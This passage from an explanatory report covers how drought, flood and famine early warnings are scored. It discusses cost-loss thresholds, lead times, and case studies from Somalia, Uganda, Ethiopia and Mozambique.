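The false alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, also rises when a hazard is rarer, even if the forecasting is no worse. If the looser trigger kept its hit rate of 75% and its false alarm rate of 19% in a place where drought came one year in 20 instead of one in five, the ratio would rise from 50% to 83%. At one year in 100 it would be 96%. Ferro and Stephenson draw a comparison with a medical test, whose chance of detecting a disease in a patient who has it does not depend on how many other people are ill. Hit rates and false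 alarm rates are therefore better than false alarm ratios for judging whether a system has improved between a dry decade and a wet one.

### Setting the weight of each error in advance

Scores affect how forecasters behave if their jobs depend on the results. The annual targets for fire weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology were a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% in each region. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) considers a forecaster who, near the end of the year, is comfortably above the hit rate target but failing the false alarm target. The best way to meet both would be to warn only when a fire weather event was almost certain.

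Other scores can also encourage bad decisions. To maximise the expected Peirce score, a forecaster should warn whenever the probability exceeds the base rate. For an event with a base rate below 1%, that means warning at a 1% chance. With the critical success index, the best threshold depends on the forecaster's past results, so a less skilful forecaster should warn at lower probabilities than a more skilful one.

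Taggart and colleagues propose deciding beforehand how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The designers choose a number α between 0 and 1, then set a penalty of α for each miss and 1 − α for each false alarm. If the chance of the event is p, the expected penalty is (1 − p)(1 − α) for warning and pα for staying silent. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by warning when p is greater than 1 − α and staying silent otherwise.

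With α = 0.75, a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm. The looser drought trigger then has a total penalty of 3.0 (2 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.25), compared with 3.5 for the stricter one and 6.0 for never warning. If misses and false alarms count equally, the stricter trigger has the lower penalty, 3.0 compared with 4.0. The two triggers tie when a miss counts twice as much as a false alarm, so the programme cannot choose between them until it has decided how much weight to give each error.

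The same method works for warnings with several levels. In an example with rain in New South Wales, the levels begin at 50 mm and 100 mm a day, and the higher threshold has four times the weight. The penalty is 3.75 points for giving no warning before more than 100 mm of rain, and 1.25 points for giving a top-level warning before less than 50 mm. Taggart and colleagues used these penalties to compare an automated forecast with the official one, which meteorologists edit by hand, at 110 places over two years. The difference between the total penalties was not statistically significant, but the errors were very different. On the 114 occasions with more than 100 mm, the automated system gave no warning 37 times and the official forecast 13 times. The official forecast also gave 80 top-level warnings that were followed by less than 50 mm, compared with 6 from the automated system. An agency that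 compared only the totals would overlook this trade-off between missed heavy rain and false alarms.

Scoring is harder when the warning levels are badly defined. Many weather services choose a warning colour from a grid of likelihood and severity. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a grid that gives a warning only when at least one severity category has a 10% chance or more. A forecast of 9% for moderate, 9% for severe and 9% for extreme rain produces no warning, but a forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse produces a yellow one. The first forecast is more dangerous, since it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. Taggart and Wilke fix this by using the chance of each severity level or worse, and they provide scores for the resulting warnings.

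### Giving credit for lead time

None of the scores so far depends on when the warning arrived. The simplest remedy is to calculate the same score separately for each lead time. In the earlier drought example, where the base rate was 25%, the September forecast has a Brier score of 0.148 and the June forecast 0.178. Always forecasting 25% would score 0.1875, so the September forecast removes 21% of the error and the June forecast only 5%.

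Hewson asks how far ahead a given type of event can be predicted. His "deterministic limit" is the lead time at which hits equal misses and false alarms combined, which gives a critical success index of 0.5. Both drought triggers score below 0.5, so by his measure their lead times exceed the limit. They can still be useful if acting costs little, because a programme may then accept more errors than hits.

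Programmes can also count a warning as a hit only if it left enough time to act. Suppose two of the looser trigger's six hits came after the last date for delivering seed. The hit rate would then be 4 in 8 for the seed programme, but still 6 in 8 for a cash programme that could start later.

*On the quantitative limits for triggering drought anticipatory actions in Mindanao* (Wolski, Crespo and colleagues) shows why a single score for the whole year can mislead. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had built a drought trigger for Mindanao, in the Philippines, from 14 indicators, including several versions of the same rainfall forecast, and weighted them identically in every season. When the researchers tested indicators at lead times of one to nine months, their usefulness varied with the season and the lead time. The researchers recommend making the trigger's skill an explicit part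 of the rules for acting on it.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Asking after a disaster who predicted it is a poor way to find good forecasters, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows. The paper uses 10,000 simulated outcomes to compare an ideal forecaster, who makes the best use of the available information, with an "extremist", who adds a large constant to every ideal forecast. Over all the outcomes, the extremist's average error was about four times as large (2.51 against 0.64), but among the most extreme 5% it was smaller (1.16 against 1.35).

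The alarmist in the drought example benefits in the same way. Over all 40 seasons, the honest forecaster has a much better Brier score. On the eight droughts alone, the alarmist does better, scoring 0.12 to the honest forecaster's 0.41. Someone who gave a 100% chance of drought every season would score zero on those eight, which is a perfect score.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that if the disaster never comes, nobody checks the forecast. A forecaster who expects questions only after disasters therefore has a reason to exaggerate the risk. An Italian court, for example, sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison over their failure to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015, but the official's conviction stood, with a shorter sentence.

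The hit rate, quoted alone, has the same flaw because it covers only the events that happened. The same is true of Practical Action's claim that forecasters predicted this century's deadliest climate disasters, which leaves out similar forecasts that no disaster followed. The solution is to score every forecast or to group cases by what was forecast, for example by counting the droughts among all the seasons with a 60% forecast. Starting from the droughts and looking for high forecasts is misleading. If the extreme cases matter most, Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that give extra weight to extreme values but still cover all the cases.

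### When a warning changes the outcome

A drought forecast does not change the rainfall, so forecasters can compare the two afterwards. A famine warning, however, can bring aid that prevents the famine. If every warning did so, an ordinary scoring table would show a false alarm ratio of 100%. But if agencies could count every predicted famine that did not happen as one they had prevented, no warning could be scored as wrong.

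On 5 September 2022, after four poor rainy seasons in Somalia, food security analysts projected famine between October and December in two districts of the Bay region and among displaced people in Baidoa, a town there. Famine is Phase 5, the worst level of the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which aid agencies use to classify hunger. An area reaches it when at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished, and two adults or four children in every 10,000 die each day from hunger or its interaction with disease.

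The projection was conditional on aid levels. FSNAU's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is expected in parts of Bay Region* (2022), a joint release from Somalia's food security analysis unit and its partners, said it was based largely on information that little aid would arrive in November and December. FEWS NET, the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network, described the assumption in a press release as no food aid at all in those months.

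Aid then increased, and nobody declared a famine. An independent panel compared the assumptions with events in IPC Famine Review Committee's *Somalia* (2022), published in December:

| Assumption behind the projection | What happened by early December |
|---|---|
| Too little aid | Agencies expanded aid, though faster in some sectors than others |
| Rain well below average | Rain was below normal, but less so than forecast |
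| Rising prices | Most prices stabilised at a high level, but not the price of water |
| High risk of epidemics | Measles killed many people, and cholera cases rose |

The analysts had said what would happen with little aid, and that condition was not met, so their warning should not count as a false alarm. But the table does not prove that aid alone prevented a famine, because rain and prices were also better than expected. The same thing happened with the next projection. In December, FEWS NET (2022) expected famine between April and June 2023 because funding for aid would run short after March. The review committee thought the conditions too uncertain to endorse this, though it called famine a strong possibility if aid did not expand. By February, FSNAU (2023) had reduced the projection to a "risk of famine" if the rains were much poorer than forecast and aid failed to reach the most vulnerable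 people. In April, FSNAU's *Nearly 6.6 million people in Somalia still face Crisis (IPC Phase 3)* (2023) reported a better rainfall forecast and lower food prices.

### What deaths and comparisons can show

Mortality estimates help to establish whether the danger was real. WHO and UNICEF's *From insight to action* (2023) estimated that the drought caused 43,000 excess deaths in Somalia in 2022, half of them among children under five. Excess deaths are those beyond the number expected without the crisis. In the report's statistical model, the national death rate rose from 0.33 to 0.38 per 10,000 people a day. That is far below the famine threshold, but rates in the worst districts can be much higher than the national average. UNICEF's *New study estimates that 71,000 drought-related "excess" deaths may have occurred* (2025) extended the estimate to 71,100 deaths between January 2022 and June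 2024, most of them in south-central regions that included Bay.

So the warning came before a disaster that killed tens of thousands of people, even though no area officially reached famine. The warning was a hit if the event being scored is mass death from drought. The review committee noted that in other famines many people died before the declaration or outside the declared area, which makes the official threshold a poor definition of the harm that people want to prevent.

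However, the model compares what happened with an imagined Somalia without a drought. Estimating what the aid achieved would require a comparison with a Somalia that had the drought but less aid. The nearest real substitute is a comparison group, such as similar districts that aid reached later. Suppose acute malnutrition rose by 4 percentage points in districts where aid arrived in October and by 12 points in similar districts where it arrived in January. The 8-point difference would be an estimate of the effect of aid. Adding it to the malnutrition level measured in the districts aided in October would indicate whether they would have crossed the 30% threshold without help.

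In Somalia it was hard to compare areas that received more aid with areas that received less. Agencies try to reach the worst-affected places first, so a simple comparison can make aid look harmful. Hungry families also moved towards the towns where aid was available, and the committee found that recent arrivals had higher malnutrition and mortality than people already there. The areas with the least aid would have been the most informative, but there were few data from the large territory controlled by the armed group al-Shabab. UNICEF reports relatively low mortality in the north-east despite severe food insecurity there, but this is suggestive at best because the regions differed in much besides aid.

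Famine killed thousands of people in Bay in 2011, and FSNAU credits timely and sustained aid with preventing another famine there in 2017. This makes it more plausible that aid mattered in 2022, although the droughts, the conflict and food prices also differed between those years. The 2022 warning appears to have identified a real emergency, and aid probably helped to keep it below the famine threshold, but nobody can say with confidence that famine would have occurred without it.

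### How accurate famine projections have been

Researchers usually test food security projections by comparing the projected phase with the phase that analysts later assign to the same place. *Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) did this for 25 countries from 2009 to 2020 and found 84% accuracy. According to *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (2024), which reviews their work, accuracy fell sharply during severe food crises.

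As with Finley's tornadoes, easy cases could account for much of the 84% overall accuracy. Many places stay in the same phase from one report to the next, so the figure needs to be compared with the accuracy of assuming no change. The lower accuracy in severe crises matters more to an aid agency, because a correct projection that a well-fed district will stay well fed is of little use to it.

Accuracy was lower in Somalia, where crises are frequent. *Food insecurity projections for anticipatory action*, by the German research institute HeiGIT, reports that between 2017 and 2025 FEWS NET's projections matched its later assessments 61.8% of the time, and the IPC's did so 64.5% of the time. Projections of mild conditions tended to be too low, and projections of severe conditions too high. Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action* adds that a projected Phase 4, one level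 below famine, was more often followed by a milder phase than by another Phase 4. Most errors were of only one phase, though errors became more common during major droughts.

HeiGIT attributes the high projections to caution, since analysts would rather overestimate a crisis than miss one. But aid could produce the same pattern by improving conditions after a severe projection. Random error could too, because the most extreme of a set of noisy projections tend to be followed by less extreme outcomes. Random error would also explain why the mild projections were too low, which neither caution nor aid does. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record how much aid each projection assumed and how much arrived.

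The later assessments are also estimates. *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (2025) examined 10,000 IPC assessments from 2017 to 2023, covering about a billion people, and found that they tend to understate the severity of crises. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's summary of the research, *Global measures consistently underestimate food insecurity*, one in five hungry people may go uncounted. Some projections may therefore have looked too severe only because the later assessment was too low.

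## Choosing the probability at which to act

The managers of a drought programme have to decide whether a 30% chance of drought is enough to act on, even if they know exactly how accurate their forecasts are. The answer depends on how much the action costs and how much harm it prevents. Meteorologists have used a simple model of this choice, the cost-loss model, since the early twentieth century.

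### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protecting a district costs C whether or not drought comes, and that an unprotected district loses L if it does. If the chance of drought is p, acting costs C for certain, while not acting costs pL on average. Acting is therefore cheaper when:

C < pL, or p > C/L

The fraction C/L is the *cost-loss ratio*. If $1 million of seed prevents a $4 million loss, the programme should act whenever the chance of drought is above 25%. At 30%, doing nothing costs $1.2 million on average, which is more than the seed, while at 10% it costs $0.4 million, which is less.

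It can thus make sense to act when the event will probably not happen. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), lists ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions, including 12.5% for gritting winter roads, 2-5% for orchard growers and 3% for drying raisins.

The simple rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If the seed prevents only half of the $4 million loss, the programme should divide its cost by $2 million instead, which doubles the threshold to 50%. The rule also assumes that acting costs the same whether or not the drought comes. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) adds an extra cost D for acting in vain, such as returning supplies to a warehouse or losing credibility. The threshold then becomes (C + D)/(L + D), so an extra cost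 of $0.5 million raises it from 25% to 33%. If the programme can instead recover half of its $1 million when no drought comes, D is negative and the threshold falls to 14%.

Three further assumptions are harder to adjust for. The probabilities must be calibrated. The programme must know C and L. It must also face the decision often enough, and have enough money to survive a run of bad outcomes, for only the average outcome to matter.

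### What two triggers are worth

If each missed drought causes a loss of $4 million, the total costs of the two drought triggers tested on 40 past seasons differ by $2 million. The looser trigger costs $12 million for 12 actions and $8 million for two missed droughts, or $20 million. The stricter one costs $6 million for six actions and $16 million for four missed droughts, or $22 million.

*Relative economic value* expresses such totals on a common scale. The baseline is the cheaper of the two policies that need no forecast, always acting and never acting:

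value = (baseline cost − cost with the forecast) / (baseline cost − cost with perfect foresight)

The value is 1 for perfect foresight, 0 for a forecast that saves nothing, and negative if the programme would do better to ignore the forecast. The table shows the total cost over 40 seasons when each action costs $1 million, with the value in brackets.

| Policy | Drought loss $2m | Drought loss $4m | Drought loss $10m |
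|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | $16m | $32m | $80m |
| Always act | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| Looser trigger | $16m (0) | $20m (0.50) | $32m (0.25) |
| Stricter trigger | $14m (0.25) | $22m (0.42) | $46m (−0.19) |
| Perfect foresight | $8m | $8m | $8m |

The stricter trigger is better when a drought costs less than $3 million, and the looser one is better when it costs more. When a drought costs $10 million, the stricter trigger is worse than acting every year, because each missed drought costs as much as ten actions.

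No single trigger is best for everyone, so one forecast should start different actions at different probabilities. A text message advising farmers to store water costs little and can go out at 15%, while cash for every household may have to wait for 50%. Similarly, according to Coughlan de Perez and colleagues, British emergency responders who tried out a new alert for extreme rainfall said that raising awareness would be the only feasible response if fewer than 70% of alerts proved correct. In the areas studied, flooding followed 9 of the 36 lowest-level alerts.

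This is also the main practical argument for publishing probabilities instead of a yes or no. Richardson compared the two for forecasts of rain five days ahead. A single model run, which predicts only whether it will rain, had no value for users with cost-loss ratios below about 20% or above 60%. The ensemble's probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold that suited their own ratio.

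Two of the scores used earlier also measure the value of a forecast. The Peirce score equals the forecast's value to a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, which is the highest value for any user. For the looser trigger, this maximum is 0.56 and occurs at a drought loss of $5 million. The improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the base rate, 28% in this example, is the share of the possible savings that all users together would gain if their ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real ratios seem to be mostly low, so neither figure describes a typical user.

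Funders often judge programmes by the benefit per dollar instead. *Future fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026), a review by the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, reports that conservative studies of anticipatory action find $1.30 to $3 in avoided losses and other benefits for each dollar spent. This ratio helps funders decide whether a programme is worth having, but it can favour the wrong trigger. With a $4 million loss, the stricter trigger prevents $2.67 of losses per dollar and the looser one $2. The looser trigger still leaves the district $2 million better off, because its additional warnings also save more than they cost.

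Poor calibration can eliminate these savings. The alarmist forecaster described earlier never gave a chance of drought below 40%. A programme with a 25% threshold that took those forecasts at face value would act every season and spend $40 million, $8 million more than if it had never acted. CAWCR notes that a threshold chosen from too small a sample may do worse on future forecasts, so the savings in the table are probably too high even for calibrated forecasts.

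### How aid agencies set triggers

Aid agencies rarely know L well enough to calculate a cost-loss ratio. More often, they start from the harm they want to prevent and ask how many false alarms they could accept. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross did this in a flood-prone area with one river gauge and six years of past forecasts.

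The team first estimated how much water causes a damaging flood by comparing river flows from a global computer model with floods reported in newspapers and aid records. They set the danger level at the flow that the river exceeds 5% of the time. Disaster managers then estimated how many times out of ten they would be willing to take each possible action in vain. About a quarter of them would not accept a single unnecessary evacuation, so the team dropped that option. For handing out water purification supplies, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground, the managers would accept acting in vain about 50% of the time.

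Finally, the team looked for a forecast probability that would keep within this limit. Water purification supplies remain useful for 30 days, so the team counted a warning as a hit if a flood came within that period. To allow for the short record, they resampled it 10,000 times. When the trigger was a 30% chance of flooding, 24% of the samples had more actions in vain than the limit of half allowed. Raising the trigger to 70% reduced this only to 18%. The team could not show from these data that the stricter trigger was much safer. The managers' limit of 50% was also uncertain, since people often say "50%" when they mean that they don't know.

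A limit on acting in vain applies to the average of all warnings, so it is not equivalent to a cost-loss ratio, which applies to each forecast. The looser drought trigger would just meet the Ugandan limit, since six of its 12 warnings were false alarms. But six of the 12 warnings came from forecasts of only 30%, and four of those six were in vain. Acting on these six saves $2 million overall if a drought costs $4 million, but loses $2 million if a drought costs $2 million, even though the trigger meets the limit in both cases.

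Ethiopia's drought plan bases its thresholds on how often the programme should act. According to IRI's guide to the plan, the working group decided that actions for a severe drought in the Somali region should start in 20% of years. For the March to May rains, forecasters calculate in December, January and February the chance that rainfall will be in the driest fifth of the historical record. They set the threshold for each month so that the highest fifth of past forecasts would have triggered action. They lower the threshold by 3.5 percentage points if the previous rainy season was drier than average, and by another 1.5 if the vegetation is poorer than average. If both apply, a threshold of 30% falls to 25%.

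These reductions make sense under the cost-loss rule. A family that has already sold animals to survive one drought may lose more in the next, which raises L and lowers C/L. Fixing the frequency also gives donors a predictable budget and avoids the need to estimate the loss. But the programme then acts about one year in five, however poor the forecast is. If forecasts only ranged from 17% to 23%, the highest fifth would still trigger action, although none could justify an action with a cost-loss ratio of 40%. IRI's planning tool helps catch such cases by listing the past years in which a proposed trigger would have led people to act in vain or fail to act.

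Climate change also makes it difficult to set a threshold. If severe droughts became more common, Ethiopia's threshold would gradually rise as new forecasts entered the record, and the programme would move back towards acting one year in five. Stephens and colleagues found that only 18% of the anticipatory action plans they reviewed assessed or allowed for future changes in hazards.

In the Philippines, OCHA described a typhoon trigger that combined probability with severity, allowing action at least three days before landfall on forecasts ranging from a 50% chance of 80,000 destroyed houses to a 95% chance of at least 5,000. If the preventable loss were proportional to the number of houses destroyed, the threshold for 80,000 houses would be one-sixteenth of the 95% threshold for 5,000, or about 6% instead of 50%. A higher threshold is defensible because a fixed fund can help only a limited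 number of families, however many houses are destroyed. OCHA later gave each region its own thresholds, and WFP began delivering help under the scheme in November 2025, four days before Typhoon Uwan's predicted landfall.

Some triggers are percentage scores rather than probabilities. The drought trigger for Mindanao is a weighted sum of indicator scores, each from 0 to 3, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Action starts above 50%, according to Wolski and colleagues. A score of 50% does not mean a 50% chance of drought, so planners cannot compare it with a cost-loss ratio until they have checked how often drought followed each score.

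### How long a sound policy can look like a failure

A trigger that saves money on average can still lose money for years. In *Playing the long game*, MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021) simulated a hazard that strikes one year in five, where a $200 action prevents a $1,000 loss. They generated 1,000 sequences of events, each 100 years long, and 1,000 sequences of forecasts for each.

With a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm ratio of 40%, it took about 20 years to be 95% confident that using the forecast would cost less than never acting. The delay is mostly due to waiting for a hit. Hits come in only 16% of years (0.2 × 0.8), so there is a 17% chance that a whole decade passes without one, while any false alarms add to the cost. With a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm ratio of 60%, similar to forecasts of very wet March to May seasons in Kenya, it took at least 50 years to reach the same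 confidence.

The results were even less favourable when MacLeod and colleagues compared the forecast with acting every year. A miss costs $800 more than acting would have, which cancels the savings from not acting in four quiet years. To be 95% confident of doing better than acting every year, a programme would need a nearly perfect hit rate.

Funders rarely give a programme 20 years to show that it works, and MacLeod and colleagues warn that an early run of misses and false alarms could lead them to cancel one that would have been worthwhile in the long run. The looser drought trigger saves $12 million over 40 seasons compared with never acting, but half of its warnings are false alarms. If funders closed every such programme whose first warning was a false alarm, they would close about half of them before they had prevented any losses. The Ugandan programme was fortunate that one of its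 project areas reported flooding after the forecast first reached the trigger in November 2015, but one hit is little evidence that the programme works.

Funders could instead agree beforehand how many seasons to wait before judging a programme, and meanwhile check whether the forecast reached the trigger and the help arrived on time. They can also gather evidence faster by supporting programmes in several regions, although one El Niño can affect many of them at once. But waiting can keep a bad programme running when its true hit rate is well below the planned one. A stopping rule could limit this risk by having funders re-examine the trigger after, for example, five false alarms in a row. If half of all warnings should be hits, that would happen by chance only 3% of the time.

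### Losses too large to average out

The long-run average is a poor guide for people who cannot recover from a loss. Suppose fodder costs a herder $100 and protects animals worth $1,000. Dividing the cost by the loss gives a threshold of 10%, but a herder who would be destitute without the animals might sensibly buy fodder at a probability of 3%.

Richardson shows that the model still works if you replace money with *utility*, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for the person concerned. You could ask the herder to choose between paying $100 for certain and accepting a stated risk of losing the herd, then vary the risk. The threshold is the risk at which the herder has no preference. This method doesn't require an estimate of the loss in dollars, but it relies on people answering consistently about small probabilities.

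Irreversible losses raise a further problem, because small risks add up. If a programme ignores a 1% risk every year because its threshold is 2%, the event has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in 50 years. The money saved in the other years can pay for damage that people can repair, but it cannot compensate for the permanent destruction of a community.

One reply is that L should include everything the community would lose afterwards, which lowers the threshold. This is right in principle, but the rule is hard to use when losses are very large. A $1 million action against a $10 billion loss is worthwhile at a probability of one in 10,000, which nobody can distinguish from one in a million using an ordinary weather record. People can imagine many disasters of this size, and no budget would cover action against them all. The action may also do permanent harm, as when a family slaughters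 its breeding animals before a drought that never comes. Cheap, reversible steps, such as reserving supplies while waiting for more information, are easier to justify. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to include waiting as a third option.

### When one group pays and another suffers

The rule assumes that the same party bears both C and L. In anticipatory action, as MacLeod and colleagues point out, donors pay for the preparations but people in the path of the disaster suffer most of the losses. Suppose that, without early action, a drought would cost a district $4 million and a donor would spend $1.5 million on emergency relief. If the donor counts only its own money, its threshold for a $1 million action is 67%. It would refuse to act on a 60% forecast, although the threshold for the district as a whole is 25%.

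The Ugandan decision on evacuation may have had a similar cause. An unnecessary evacuation does considerable political and reputational damage, partly to the managers who order it, whereas residents would suffer the worst consequences of staying. But false alarms harm residents too. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recount that farmers in southern Africa planted less land because a drought was forecast during the 1997-98 El Niño, but the drought did not occur.

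The usual reply is to count everyone's costs and losses, whoever pays. This still requires a judgement about fairness, since $100 matters far more to a poor herder than to a government. Adding up dollars would favour protecting expensive property over poor households, so a programme meant to help the poorest has good reason to give their losses more weight. It can then set the trigger with the people at risk before the season starts, when nobody yet has to defend a particular decision.

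### Probabilities and losses that nobody can check

In Uganda, the record was too short to show whether floods followed half of the forecasts that gave a 50% chance of flooding, and the 95% confidence intervals ran nearly from 0 to 100%. The losses are often just as uncertain. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* applied a version of the cost-loss model to cities and found that a forecast's value depended heavily on assumptions about how losses compound. In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also accept that the method values forecasts accurately for aid agencies only under certain conditions.

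With a $4 million loss, the programme would act every season, however safe the season looked, if it ignored the probabilities and chose the option with the smaller possible regret. Acting in vain wastes $1 million, while failing to act before a drought costs $3 million more than acting would have. Over the 40 seasons, the programme would spend $40 million to avoid $32 million of losses.

Ranges are usually better than single estimates. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recommend varying the estimates of probability and cost to see when the decision changes. Suppose that experts can say only that the chance of a flood is between 5% and 40%. An action with a cost-loss ratio of 2% is worthwhile anywhere in that range, while one with a ratio of 60% is never worthwhile. If the ratio is between 5% and 40%, whether the action is worthwhile depends on where in the range the true probability lies,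 so the programme has to decide how cautious to be. Any further research should go into the estimates that could change the decision.

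## How much lead time is needed and what it costs in accuracy

The cost-loss rule assumes that help arrives in time to prevent the loss. Seed that arrives after planting prevents very little, so a programme also needs to know the last day on which a warning would still leave enough time to act. Planners can find that day by working backwards from the date when people need the help.

### Counting back from planting

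Suppose that families need drought-tolerant seed by 1 November. The durations below are invented, but aid agencies describe steps like these.

| Step | Days | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out the seed in the villages | 14 | 18 October |
| Truck it to the districts | 10 | 8 October |
| Register households (during the purchase) | 21 | 17 September |
| Buy the seed and receive it at the warehouse | 30 | 8 September |
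| Release the money | 10 | 29 August |
| Check the forecast and decide | 7 | 22 August |

The deadline for the warning is 22 August, 71 days before planting. Registration adds no time because it happens during the purchase. ECMWF publishes a new seasonal forecast on the fifth of each month, so this programme must use August's. The September forecast would usually be more accurate, but it comes two weeks too late.

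A contract signed in advance might cut the purchase time from 30 days to 10. This would move the deadline by only nine days, to 31 August, because registering households would then take longer than the purchase. If the programme also kept its list of households up to date, the deadline would move to 11 September and the programme could wait for the September forecast.

A forecast that arrives after the deadline has no value for this action, however accurate it is. Even with a 90% chance of drought, the programme would spend $1 million on seed and prevent none of the $4 million loss. In the earlier example of 100 seasons with forecasts in June and September, acting on every June forecast of 30% or more saves $18 million compared with never acting. Acting on the September forecasts by the same rule saves $34 million if the seed still arrives in time. The difference is $160,000 a season, which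 is the most the programme should pay for standing contracts and up-to-date lists if their only benefit is to let it wait until September. A late forecast may still help with other decisions, such as whether to pay out cash in January.

In Lesotho, a lead time of about four months was too short to get seed to farmers before planting. The trigger for severe drought was reached in July 2023, and farmers plant in November and December. According to WFP's *Anticipating the impact of drought in Lesotho* (2025), warning messages went out from September, but some cash due in November came in January, and the seed came in January and February. Workers finished drilling boreholes and filling water tanks only between April and June. WFP attributes the delays partly to slow procurement, registration and data entry, and it could have done much of this work before July.

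In April 2024, WFP compared recipients with similar households that had not received its aid, and estimated that the help, though late, had reduced the share of people with poor diets by 8 percentage points. Diets were best among those who had received seed as well as cash, perhaps because families used the seed in vegetable gardens. WFP had also supplied shade nets and training in gardening. The comparison adjusts only for the household differences that WFP measured, so some of the estimated reduction may have other causes.

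Other programmes have had similar delays. WFP's *People's experience of anticipatory action* (2025) reports that families in Mozambique received a payment due in March 2024 in April, together with the next one. That June, a farmer in Sofala province said the aid had stopped, although the two hardest months were still to come. IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, reviewed five simplified plans that national societies had activated by June 2025. The hazard arrived in three cases, and in two of those the society had acted much closer to the event than planned. A lead time measured on past forecasts is therefore likely to be longer than the one people get.

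### Mozambique's two-stage trigger

Programmes that need more time to act have to use earlier forecasts, which are usually less accurate. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues found that about 66% of districts in northern Mozambique get their best drought forecast for November to January in November itself. The aid programme cannot use that forecast because delivering help takes at least one full month.

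An earlier forecast is sometimes better than the latest one. In central Mozambique, 55% of districts get their best results for December to February from the August forecast, about four months ahead. Some of this may be luck, because a typical district has only about five severe droughts in the record.

The country's drought programme, Ready, Set & Go, uses two forecasts to deal with the trade-off. It measures rainfall over two or three months with the Standardized Precipitation Index, which gives the difference from normal in standard deviations. A value of −1 or lower counts as a severe drought. Each month, analysts calculate the share of ensemble runs that predict a severe drought and compare it with a threshold for that district, forecast month and rainfall period.

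In Chibuto district, for example, the August forecast for October and November can start the "Ready" phase if it exceeds its threshold, and staff then prepare documents and purchases. If the September forecast for the same period also exceeds its threshold, the "Set" phase activates the plan, and in the "Go!" phase the money is paid out and staff deliver the help. If the September forecast stays below its threshold, the programme has paid only for the preparation.

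Guimarães Nobre and colleagues chose the thresholds by testing every pair from 0% to 100% in one-point steps, or 10,201 pairs for each district, rainfall period and pair of months. They kept only pairs that met criteria agreed with the government and other partners. The "general" criteria require a pair to detect at least 55% of past severe droughts, with less than 35% of alerts in vain and action about one year in seven. The "emergency" criteria, for districts already in trouble (for example, after a drought the year before), require a pair to detect at least 70%, but allow up to 45% of alerts to be in vain and action one year in six. Officials choose between the two sets of criteria after assessing each district around April and May.

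The researchers compared the system with three simpler ones. Two of the three act on a single alert, and two use forecasts that have not been corrected for the model's bias.

| | One alert, raw | One alert, corrected | Two alerts, raw | Ready, Set & Go (two alerts, corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General triggers** | | | | |
| Hit rate | 62% | 62% | 64% | 64% |
| False alarm ratio | 21% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
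| Lead time to prepare (months) | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Districts covered | 59% | 61% | 73% | 76% |
| **Emergency triggers** | | | | |
| Hit rate | 72% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| False alarm ratio | 29% | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| Lead time to prepare (months) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Districts covered | 42% | 43% | 59% | 63% |

Coverage is the share of districts with a trigger that meets the general criteria, not the share of droughts the system catches. It averages 76%, with 87% for the first part of the rainy season and 64% for the second. Requiring a second alert adds 14 to 20 percentage points to coverage, whereas correcting the forecasts adds only one to four. The extra month of lead time appears to run from the first alert, so staff have longer to prepare, but families do not necessarily get help a month earlier.

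Requiring two alerts a month apart should reduce false alarms, since some errors in the first forecast will be gone by the second. But both forecasts come from the same model and start from similar ocean conditions, so they share many errors. If one forecast gave a false alarm in 19% of drought-free seasons, two forecasts with independent errors would both give false alarms in under 4%. The improvement in Mozambique was far smaller, with the false alarm ratio falling from 21% to 16%.

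These figures probably overstate the system's performance. The researchers chose and scored the triggers on the same hindcasts, for 1993 to 2021. A programme that acts one year in seven would have acted about four times in that period. In a district with five severe droughts, a pair of thresholds could qualify by catching three of them with one false alarm, and with 10,201 pairs to choose from, some could do so by luck. The single-alert systems had only 101 thresholds to choose from, so they were less likely to qualify by luck. The average hit rates also leave out every district where no trigger qualified.

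The definition of a false alarm is also lenient. Guimarães Nobre and colleagues count an alert as in vain only if the index stays above −0.68, because they consider help still useful in a fairly dry season. About a quarter of seasons are at least that dry, so random alerts would have a false alarm ratio of about 75%, compared with 84% under the strict definition. The system's 16% is still far better than chance, but it is not comparable with ratios that use the strict definition.

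The seasons since 2021 are a fairer test, because the researchers did not use them to choose the triggers. The programme acted in nine districts before the severe drought of 2023-24. But all nine alerts were for the same El Niño, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate successes would be.

### Waiting for more data

Some warnings depend on noticing a change that has already begun, such as magma rising under a volcano. Collecting more data makes a false alarm less likely but delays the alert. Statisticians call the problem of balancing false alarms against delay *quickest detection*.

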